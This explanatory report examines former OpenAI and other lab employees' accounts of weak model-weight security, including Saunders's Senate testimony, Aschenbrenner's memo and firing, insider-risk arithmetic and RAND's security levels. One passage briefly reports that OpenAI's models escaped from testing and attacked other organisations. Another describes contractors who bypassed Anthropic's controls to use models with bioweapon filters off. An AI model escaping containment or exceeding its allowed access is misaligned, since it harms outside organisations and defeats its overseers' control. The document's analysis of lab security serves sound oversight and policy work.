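# What former frontier AI lab employees have said about security weaknesses, and how far their accounts can be trusted

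## Model weights and the people inside a lab who can reach them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2024, former employees have warned publicly that these companies guard their models poorly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired, described a memo he had written there about foreign espionage. Others signed open letters or spoke anonymously to reporters. The best-known warning came from William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that hundreds of the company's engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

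Few people outside a lab can check a claim like that. Saunders attached to the testimony an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which current and former lab employees had signed. The signatories wrote that the companies know a great deal about how good their protective measures are, but have only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with the public. Former employees saw systems that no outsider saw, but only from their own jobs and only until they left. The wording of their claims also matters, because "someone could have taken the model" needs different evidence from "everyone could read the code".

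### What a thief would be taking

A large language model's weights are the numbers that determine what it can do. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly as the model processes an enormous amount of text. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million and that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. The resulting weights are stored in "what amounts to a single computer file", according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on government approval of frontier models. Anyone who has that file is in much the same position as if they had trained the model.

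A thief who has the weights needs little else to run the model. RAND listed two requirements, hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture. It put the cost of running the model in 2024 at an estimated half a cent or less for roughly 750 words, and a thief might work out the architecture, or how the numbers fit together, from the file itself. A lab controls its model through the service customers use, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot delete that copy or stop the thief from making more.

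RAND counted one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, which its chief executive confirmed in early 2024. Neither appears to have been a break-in. Meta was giving its model to approved researchers when a download link appeared on a public forum, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. RAND's count is therefore consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The absence of public cases is only weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

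Weights are also large, which helps defenders if they limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Without a limit, copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2.2 hours. Stretching that copy over a full year requires a cap of about 250 kilobits per second, which still allows roughly five thousand words of text per second. That is plenty for a research server but far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, which may be part of the reason RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, with almost no side effects. Others thought they would fail and badly hurt legitimate use.

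Source code is a separate asset from model weights. It consists of the programs a lab uses to prepare data, train models and serve them to customers, and someone who copies only the code still has to gather the data and pay for the training run. News reports of breaches often blur this distinction. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, but access to code does not necessarily give access to a model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps most of its code in one shared repository, which the company says contains no weights.

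Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models. Examples in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) include new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, and techniques that improve a model after its main training or make a finished model cheaper to run. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen weights file gives the thief one ready-to-use model, while a stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

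Methods are much harder to protect than weights. A method may fit into a few sentences, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and stole private information about its technology. This kind of theft doesn't require access to the servers that hold the weights.

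### Permission, ability and theft

Several groups inside a lab routinely work with the weights. Training engineers save them to disk repeatedly as the model learns. Researchers load a trained model to study it or adjust it further. Deployment engineers put copies on the servers that handle customer requests and on those used by the lab's own staff. Some copies go to machines the lab does not own, either in data centres rented from cloud companies or on the premises of another organisation that runs the model.

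Hardly any of this work requires a person to read the whole file. Most of it could be done through an interface that runs the model without letting anyone copy it, and RAND recommended building such interfaces. Its experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have permission to access the weights directly. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure until the number falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut like that unnecessary, infeasible or not worth the cost. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights, and expected labs to move them back into data centres.

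Access controls are technical rules that set which people and programs may read, change or copy a file. When an engineer requests a weights file, the system verifies their identity, usually with a password and a second proof such as a physical security key. It then checks whether they have permission and logs the request. A stricter system also requires a colleague's approval.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone get past those rules. It might be a server nobody updated, a permission set too broadly, or a second copy of the file in a less protected place. It can exist for years without anyone using it.

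"Could have stolen the weights" can describe an engineer whom the lab allows to open the file, or one who lacks permission but could get in through a vulnerability. Neither meaning implies that anyone took the weights. Saunders's claim is of the second kind and includes no allegation of theft. A permissions list shows who was allowed in, and a bug report or later fix shows that a flaw existed, but theft leaves a trace only if someone logged the transfer or the copy turns up somewhere. An ordinary engineer who has left a lab can be a good witness to permissions and flaws, but will usually be a poor one on whether anybody exploited them.

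People can also bypass a control and misuse a model without touching its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that came to light in April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms. They had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself to the company's service, and had used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Because the models never left Anthropic's control, the company was able to contain the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it could not have shut off a stolen copy of the weights.

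### Three kinds of insider

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a company's systems or offices. Some insiders betray their employer, for example because they have a grievance or see a chance to sell what they know. Others take the job to steal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns of deceptive remote-hiring schemes, in which a lab may never meet the person it hires.

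A second kind of insider acts for somebody else, under pressure or for a reward. RAND's list of ways to get at weights includes bribes and extortion, and the agenda adds foreign recruitment. US prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer at the time, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in October 2026. AsiaOne reports that Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. That remains an allegation, and it is unclear whether anyone directed him. A recorder in a meeting room could capture conversations about plans and methods, but it could not copy weights.

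The third kind is an honest employee whose password an attacker steals or whose laptop an attacker infects. The lab's systems then treat the attacker as the employee. The breach of the password manager LastPass began this way, when an attacker exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

A figure like "hundreds of engineers" can be alarming even if every one of them was loyal, because each person who can reach the weights gives an attacker one more laptop to infect and one more person to bribe. Background checks, which the agenda wants the government to help with, help against the first two kinds of insider but not the third. Reducing the number of people with access, and giving the rest an interface that does not allow copying, helps against all three.

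### A scale for the claims

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a lab could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. Level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged that level impossible to achieve in 2024.

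The scale covers insider threats only from level 3 up, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab that stops at level 2. Some former employees' accounts can be placed roughly on this scale. A lab whose researchers keep weights on laptops fails level 2, which requires that weights stay on servers. A lab whose engineers can bypass the access controls falls short of level 3, however well it defends against outside hackers.

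Rating a lab's security level takes judgement, and some of that judgement comes from insiders. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four more had previously done so. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes that rating to two people familiar with the matter. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security and agrees with the rating.

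### The main accounts, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Speaker | Lab | Form | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, public in June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Internal memo, which he later described in an interview | Security was too weak to keep foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets |
| June 2024 | Current and former employees | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Open letter, "A Right to Warn" | Labs know how adequate their protective measures are and have little duty to tell anyone |
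| September 2024 | Saunders | OpenAI | Senate testimony | For long periods, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4 |
| 2026, by November | Will DePue, who resigned in April 2026 | OpenAI | Post on X, which AsiaOne quoted | AI leaders in a tight race will not give up speed for security |
| November 2026 | Five unnamed people | OpenAI | News report in AsiaOne | Staff warned leaders that outsiders could get sensitive information with relative ease |
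| December 2026 | Two unnamed people | OpenAI, Anthropic | Financial Times report, which Faisal summarised | Both labs sit at or just below RAND's level 3 |

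## The 2024 Senate testimony that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4

Saunders gave the only account in that table under oath. He had spent three years at OpenAI on the alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team and worked on understanding and controlling advanced AI. An undated ARC Evals staff page, *William Saunders*, lists his subjects at OpenAI as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising systems that may outdo their supervisors). ARC Evals is a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI, Saunders was a software engineer and machine-learning researcher at Google and at Ought, a research nonprofit. *Scoop*, which the AI critic Gary Marcus published shortly before the hearing, dates Saunders's resignation to 15 February 2024.

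Interpretability researchers have to load models and examine the numbers inside them, so Saunders probably worked more directly with the weights than most people at the company and would have noticed how hard or easy they were to access. But he did not work on security or look after the servers, and he may have learned about some of the flaws secondhand.

The hearing took place on 17 September 2024, before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses: Saunders; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had sat on OpenAI's board; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, is a lightly edited text of the whole session. In it, Josh Hawley,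 the subcommittee's senior Republican, observes that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said, and that these four had less of one. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat in the chair, then asked the witnesses to stand and swear to tell the truth.

Two federal laws cover lying to a Senate subcommittee. A witness commits perjury by wilfully stating, under oath, something material that they do not believe to be true. A separate law can apply to knowingly false statements made in a committee's investigation or review, with or without an oath, so it could also cover written testimony. Each offence carries up to five years in prison. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads.

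Saunders testified under oath, which is a decent reason to think he did not make the story up. The oath is a much weaker reason to trust his estimate of how many engineers could have stolen GPT-4, because a prosecutor could convict him of perjury only by proving that he did not believe the number he gave.

### What he claimed

Saunders said that OpenAI had not made internal security a priority. He said that for "long periods of time" while he worked there, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of others "bypass access controls" and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

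Saunders said the engineers could have bypassed access controls, so he was describing a security weakness, not several hundred people with authorized access to GPT-4. He did not say how many of them knew about the weakness. If hundreds did, OpenAI was tolerating a widely known weakness. If only a handful did, the others could have stolen GPT-4 only in the sense that they would have found the weakness if they had looked for it.

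The plural in "long periods" suggests that the flaws came and went, perhaps because someone closed one and another opened, or because a flaw disappeared when the company moved to new machines. Saunders gave no dates, but he mentioned GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 according to its system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. He left in February 2024, so his testimony implies that at least one such period fell within those eighteen months. He did not say how much of that time was affected, and some of the periods may have come earlier, when the most advanced system was an older model.

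A security weakness was most dangerous early in that period. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023, so for about seven months a thief would have had a model more capable than anything on the market, and the public did not yet know what it could do.

News reports put OpenAI's whole staff at about 770 people in November 2023, so even two hundred engineers would have been about a quarter of the company, and a bigger share earlier on. Saunders never explained the "hundreds" figure, but he may have meant a whole category of staff, perhaps everybody with an account on the research computers, rather than people whose access he had checked one by one. He was in a good position to know what he could have done himself. His claim about hundreds of colleagues depends on their having had the same kind of account, the same permissions and roughly the same skills.

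The "or" matters too. Saunders was saying that any one of these people could have done it alone, with no need for an accomplice.

Saunders spoke in that sentence of stealing "AI systems", not "weights", though the weights are the natural reading. A thief would have to read the file and then get it out of OpenAI's systems, and Saunders did not separate the two steps. It is unknown whether OpenAI limited outgoing traffic at the time, or whether anybody would have noticed the theft. An engineer who would set off an alarm while copying GPT-4 is a much smaller danger than one who could copy it undetected, and the testimony is consistent with both.

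### "Engineers" or "employees"

The written testimony has "hundreds of other engineers". In Hendrix's transcript, Saunders told the senators "hundreds of other employees".

This is unlikely to be a transcription error, because the two words sound nothing alike and Saunders strayed from his prepared text elsewhere. For example, in his written statement he accused OpenAI of putting deployment ahead of rigour, but at the hearing he said "speed of deployment". Blumenthal had the written statements added to the official record, so it contains both versions.

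"Employees" could include recruiters, lawyers and office staff, and if they could have stolen GPT-4, the flaws must have been very easy to exploit. "Engineers" suggests people who already worked on the company's systems and knew them well. Saunders may have meant the same thing both times, since every engineer is an employee. "Engineers" is safer to rely on because he had time to choose it for his written testimony, and it is also the more modest claim.

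### Research velocity

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked whether promotions and bonuses at AI companies rewarded safety or speed. Harris recalled an acquaintance at Facebook who avoided teams like Harris's because they could never show what they had achieved. Saunders said one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", or how fast researchers can work. He said the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that would give researchers extra work or require them to use a more secure system that slowed them down.

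He gave no example, but it is easy to see how that could happen. A researcher testing an idea may load several versions of a model in one day. In a tightly run lab, each load might need a colleague's approval and a special machine cut off from the internet. Across hundreds of researchers, the company would lose many experiments to these steps. A lab that won't accept that loss tends to end up with broad permissions and spare copies in convenient places, which let flaws like the ones Saunders described appear and persist.

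Saunders was one of the researchers this policy spared, so he could see how little the company asked of him. He was less well placed to know why its leaders chose as they did, or what security measures they had considered and rejected. His account of their motives has some support. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI staff took security concerns to top executives and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, whose post about speed and security appears in the table above, also used Saunders's word, "velocity".

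*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the same kind of choice in a different setting. It reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. This has no bearing on whether anyone could have stolen GPT-4 in 2023, but it does suggest that Saunders was describing a lasting habit and not just one team's grievance.

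When Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hold back American companies in their competition with China, Saunders argued that a country cannot keep a lead without being very careful about security. He described how everyone could lose: a lab builds a cutting-edge system, a foreign government steals it before anybody understands that it is dangerous, and the two countries end up in a standoff, each afraid of what the other will do with it. This is a reasonable answer to executives who say they cannot slow down, at least if theft is likely. If theft is unlikely, a lab might still gain by taking the risk, and the dispute between Saunders and his old employer is largely about how likely theft is.

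Saunders had made a related point earlier, when Blumenthal read out a post by Jan Leike, Saunders's former manager and the former head of the Superalignment team. Leike had written that OpenAI should put much more effort into areas including security and confidentiality. Saunders said that for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would first have to "nail security" so that nobody could steal such a model before its makers knew what it could do.

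Saunders expected OpenAI to reply that it was improving. He and other employees who had resigned doubted that it would be "ready in time" for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He thought it plausible that someone could build such a system in as little as three years, or by September 2027. He also put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more. His doubt is a forecast that rests on this timeline as much as on anything he saw. He extended it to the whole industry, arguing that every company has the same incentive to hurry, but his evidence of flaws came only from OpenAI.

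### What the senators did not ask

In his testimony, Saunders did not identify the flaws, say when they existed, or give a basis for his figure of hundreds of engineers. He also did not say whether he or anyone else had reported the flaws, or whether OpenAI had fixed them.

No senator asked Saunders about his sworn testimony that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4, or whom he had told. Seven senators questioned the witnesses that afternoon. Saunders answered five questions, all from Blumenthal, on Leike's post, whistleblower protection, company incentives, innovation, and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Marsha Blackburn addressed him by name, then turned to Toner to ask about Meta's use of people's photographs and posts. The rest of the session was mostly about election deepfakes, licensing, payment for journalists, and sexual images of children. These are serious subjects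 and each round lasted five minutes, but the omission is still surprising.

That question could have led to checkable evidence, because an engineer who reports a flaw usually leaves a dated ticket or e-mail, and a Senate committee can ask a company for its records. In July 2024, five senators had already written to Altman to ask, among other things, how OpenAI identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats. The Office of Senator Schatz released the letter.

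Toner, who also testified, served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, which covers most of the period when GPT-4 could have been stolen. If staff took their security worries to the board, as AsiaOne's sources say, she may have heard some of them. Hawley asked her at length about Altman and safety processes, and she answered as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, but nobody asked her about stolen models.

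Saunders may have had good reasons to be brief, since he had only a few minutes to speak and a precise account of a flaw that might still exist would have helped thieves. The open letter attached to his testimony complains that broad confidentiality agreements stop staff from voicing concerns, and he told the senators that OpenAI had also made departing employees choose between their equity and their right to criticise the company. He supported a Californian bill, SB 1047, partly because it would have let employees take such concerns to the state's attorney general. Marcus reported three main worries from Saunders's earlier interview: that nobody was prepared for much more powerful AI, that one person at the top of a company could make enormous decisions, and that outsiders had too little say. Theft of models was not among them, perhaps because Saunders thought it a smaller matter or preferred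 to raise it first in front of senators.

After a hearing, senators can send witnesses further questions in writing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for this hearing has the four opening statements but no answers to written questions.

### OpenAI's answer, and the missing colleagues

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to this claim, though it may have given a reporter an answer that got little notice. Three statements are close enough to a reply to be mistaken for one.

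Ten weeks before the hearing, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told Cyber Daily that the company disagreed with many claims made by another former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, including "his characterisations of our security". The dispute concerned, in particular, a break-in that had happened before he joined. In The Decoder's report on the hearing, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, OpenAI insisted that there were "no shortcuts in our safety process". It was answering a complaint that it had tested a different model, GPT-4o, for only a week.

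OpenAI's last response came in November 2026, when reporters asked about years of staff complaints. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, told them that OpenAI is among the most targeted organisations in the world and spends heavily on protection against insiders, criminals and states. In the same exchange, the company said that its main code repository holds no model weights. That assurance covers only one storage location, and Saunders never said that the weights were there.

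So OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied that such flaws existed in 2022 and 2023. Its silence is slight evidence that they did. The company has the logs and old bug reports, and it was quick to contradict Aschenbrenner. But companies seldom discuss old security holes, and a flat denial would have invited former staff to come forward with details.

None of Saunders's former colleagues appears to have publicly backed his specific claim about GPT-4 either. The closest support is the report in AsiaOne, whose five sources describe years of complaints to leadership about internal vulnerabilities, starting before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The timing is consistent with his claim, since GPT-4 had finished training a few months before that release. The details match less well, because the sources talked mainly about code that too many people could read and research notes on GitHub and Slack,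 which concern algorithmic secrets more than weights. Saunders may also be one of the five, in which case the report is not fully independent of his testimony.

The report does help explain how an alignment researcher came to know about weaknesses in the company's security. Anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects far from their own work, so a curious engineer could learn a good deal about how the systems fitted together and where they fitted badly.

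Saunders probably could have accessed GPT-4 for some period. He was describing his own position under oath, and others at the company also complained of lax controls. His claim that hundreds of engineers had such access may well be right, but it is less certain because it rests on his own unexplained estimate.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

The Decoder quoted the key sentence nearly word for word from Saunders's written testimony, which has "engineers", but presented it as something he "said". At the hearing he said "employees". This is a small slip that most reporters make when they work from a prepared text.

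The article also confuses safety with security in its opening paragraphs. It says Saunders accused OpenAI of neglecting security in favour of speed, but the quotation it uses as support is his warning that without rigorous testing, developers might miss a dangerous capability. That warning was about what a model might do, not whether someone could steal it. The Decoder is a German outlet, and the confusion may have arisen because German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both ideas. A reader could easily conclude that all four witnesses had complained of poor security, when only Saunders described flaws that would have let someone take a model.

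The summary attached to the same article describes OpenAI in the present tense as "neglecting security". It mentions weaknesses in the company's internal measures but omits the long periods and the hundreds of engineers. Saunders had spoken of the past. He had left seven months before the hearing and could no longer see for himself what the company was doing. Changes like these make a past observation about particular flaws sound like a judgment of the company today, which is much easier to repeat and impossible to check.

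### Why it matters whether the number is 20 or 300

An outsider can bribe, threaten or hack even loyal staff, and a short calculation shows how fast that risk grows with their number.

Suppose that over a year each person has the same chance, $p$, of falling to an attacker in one of these ways, and that what happens to one person has no effect on the others. The chance that all $n$ people escape is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that the attacker gets at least one of them is

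$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| People who could reach the weights | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |

Both rates are invented, and 300 stands in for "hundreds". Nobody has published a real rate for lab staff, and the labs may not know it themselves. But whenever the individual risk is tiny, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the size of the group, so fifteen times as many people carry about thirteen times the risk. At 1% each, a group of 300 almost certainly includes someone whom an attacker has reached.

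The $n$ in the formula has to include everyone who could get in, whether by permission or through a flaw. If OpenAI had allowed 20 people to open the file but left a flaw that 300 could use, then $n$ was 300, and giving fewer people permission would have done almost nothing until somebody fixed the flaw.

An attacker who had gained access to an engineer's laptop would still have had to find the flaw, use it and get the file out. If only one in ten attackers managed that, the risk per person would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the risk from 300 people would fall from 26% to about 3%.

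The weakest assumption in this calculation is that people's risks are independent. Staff at one company use the same software and receive the same fake emails, so their risks tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that there is no risk in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth a skilled group targets the lab and each person's chance of being compromised is 1%. The average per person is still 0.1% a year. But in a year picked at random, the chance of at least one compromise among 300 people is about 9.5%, compared with 26% if the risks were independent. For 20 people it is 1.8%, barely lower than with independent risks. Cutting the group from 300 to 20 therefore reduces the risk about fivefold instead of thirteenfold. In the extreme case, a single flaw in software that everybody runs exposes all of them or none, and the size of the group makes no difference. When several people are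 compromised at once, though, the attacker can pick the most useful account.

An attacker who learns that only 20 people can reach the weights will put far more effort into targeting each of them. But the lab can also give 20 people locked-down laptops, careful vetting and someone to call when a stranger offers them money, which would be hard to do well for 300.

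## A fired researcher's memo on Chinese espionage

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a colleague of Saunders on the Superalignment team, told OpenAI in writing that he worried it could not keep out a foreign government. Saunders's related complaint was that many employees could have taken a model.

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19, then worked for the Future Fund, a foundation that collapsed in November 2022 along with the fortune of its backer, the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. He later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team when it was new, and the company fired him in April 2024. Almost everything known about the memo comes from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released on 4 June 2024. Patel, who introduced him as a friend, raised OpenAI's likely defence once but did not press him for dates or documents.

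### The memo

Aschenbrenner said in the interview that he wrote the memo because he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. The memo appears to be unpublished, so it is unclear whether he used that phrase in it, what weaknesses he listed or what he asked the company to do.

He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later there was "a major security incident", which he did not describe, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him. He gathered that the board had been pressing them about security. He then received a formal warning from HR, and he said someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.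 He conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

The memo's main judgment is easier to support than the story around it. If Aschenbrenner meant only that OpenAI could not withstand the strongest states, few experts would have disagreed, because RAND thought no lab could. But he told Patel that the labs could not resist even ordinary economic espionage, which private companies can resist if they try. His example was quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret for years even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could give away most of what makes them money.

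Some later evidence supports this. Ratings that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 still put OpenAI short of the security needed against state hackers, and the company was probably no better protected in 2023, when it was much smaller. The five sources in AsiaOne also recalled employees arguing that foreign governments could access the company's technology fairly easily. Aschenbrenner may be one of those five, and he and Saunders worked on the same team, so it is unclear how independent the three accounts are.

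### Two accounts of the dismissal

The Information first reported the dismissal in April 2024, writing that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the situation, and its reporters could not determine what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he and others had pushed OpenAI to say what the leak was. The company cited a document he had written in 2023 about the safety and security measures labs would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. It contained a link to internal slides, which did not work for outsiders. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

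He found this absurd, because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year horizon in July 2023. His point is fair but incomplete, since a company can announce a research deadline and still not want outsiders to read its internal planning. He also said that OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time. Only people who worked there could confirm that, though three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 for a "breach of trust" also insisted that they had followed the working norms of the time, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

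Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him. When Patel asked whether that meant sending the memo to the board, Aschenbrenner said it meant the earlier warning he had received over it. By his account, OpenAI had two complaints against him, and neither alone would have led to his firing.

OpenAI replied a month after the interview, when its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024) reprints the article with the full statement.

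The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI disciplined him for going around his managers to the board, and later fired him because the shared document was a second offence. Bourgeois could then truthfully say that his concerns had not led to his dismissal, and he could truthfully say that he would have kept his job without the memo. She did not deny that he had received a warning. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked about his account in June.

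Aschenbrenner also gave Patel other possible reasons for his dismissal. Before he was fired, a lawyer had questioned him about his views on AI progress, how secure AGI should be and whether government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff had signed a letter that helped bring Altman back, but Aschenbrenner had not. OpenAI also accused him of holding back information during its inquiry, because he did not at first remember whom he had sent the document to, and of discussing AI policy with outsiders in ways it disliked.

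He said the company found the document when it went through all his digital records. If so, it was presumably already looking for something, perhaps evidence against a troublesome employee or the source of some other leak.

Aschenbrenner's warning probably counted against him. His account is detailed and includes unflattering facts about himself, and OpenAI's denial is a single clause that doesn't address the warning. But this is one man's recollection of what the company told him, and he was angry about it. Others described the firing in stronger terms than he did. According to Transformer's headline, he was fired for raising concerns to the board, while Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that he had allegedly leaked to journalists. Neither matches what Aschenbrenner says the company told him, which was that he had sent a document to three researchers.

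### The 2023 break-in

The New York Times article of 4 July 2024 was mainly about a theft that OpenAI had kept quiet. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. Two people familiar with the incident told the paper that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

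In that account, the hacker got employees' conversations about how the technology was designed, which may have included algorithmic secrets. Nothing in the account suggests that the hacker took weights or source code. The value of the conversations depends on what employees had typed. A remark that one approach had failed, or a few lines on what had worked, could save a rival months of work.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the theft at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they did not see the theft as a national security matter.

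OpenAI's reason for not telling the public was at least a familiar one. American data breach laws mostly protect people whose personal information has been stolen, so a company that loses its own secrets can often legally stay silent. OpenAI's reason for not telling the FBI was weaker. A private hacker can sell stolen information to a government, and some governments use private hackers to hide their role in a theft. The FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out whether this hacker had such ties, but the company did not ask it.

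The public learned of the break-in about fifteen months after the staff did, and only because two people talked to a newspaper. "A Right to Warn" had criticized this kind of gap a month earlier.

Bourgeois's statement confirms that an incident happened and that the board knew of it. The claims about what the hacker took and what the executives thought about it come from the two anonymous sources. The article also reports that the news made some employees fear that China could steal the technology, and that it caused divisions within the company over the risks of AI. So Aschenbrenner was not alone in his worry, though it is unclear how many others shared it.

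### Whether this was the incident he meant

The New York Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" on a podcast, and that he sent his memo to the board after the breach. Bourgeois objected to his description of "this incident" and said OpenAI had dealt with it and reported it to the board before he joined.

His own dates support her. He told Patel that he lost his job right before his cliff, the date when a new employee's first shares become theirs, usually after a year. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, so he probably started no earlier than April 2023, about when executives told staff about the break-in.

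But if the order of events he gave Patel is right, the break-in was not the trigger. He said he wrote the memo a few weeks before the major incident, and the break-in happened before he worked at OpenAI. The board members had also known about the break-in since the spring, so it would have been an odd reason to go to them in a hurry.

Patel's transcript now has a footnote at the words "major security incident" stating that an item previously linked there was not the one Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote does not identify either item.

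Either the New York Times is right and Aschenbrenner misremembered the sequence, perhaps because he learned the details of the break-in only after writing the memo, or there was a second incident in 2023 that neither he nor OpenAI has described publicly. The second explanation is more likely because it fits his dates, OpenAI's dates and the footnote. If it is correct, Bourgeois was rebutting something he had not said, probably because she was answering the version that reporters put to her.

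If there was a second incident, outsiders cannot judge how serious it was, because "major" could describe a theft of research or an exposed password caught in time.

### What he wrote in "Situational Awareness"

On the day the interview came out, Aschenbrenner released "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays predicting AGI by about 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, wrote that the series' claims rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, is much broader and angrier than anything Aschenbrenner said about his own memo. In it he wrote that the leading labs treat security as an afterthought, can barely fend off amateur hackers, and are handing the secrets of AGI to China.

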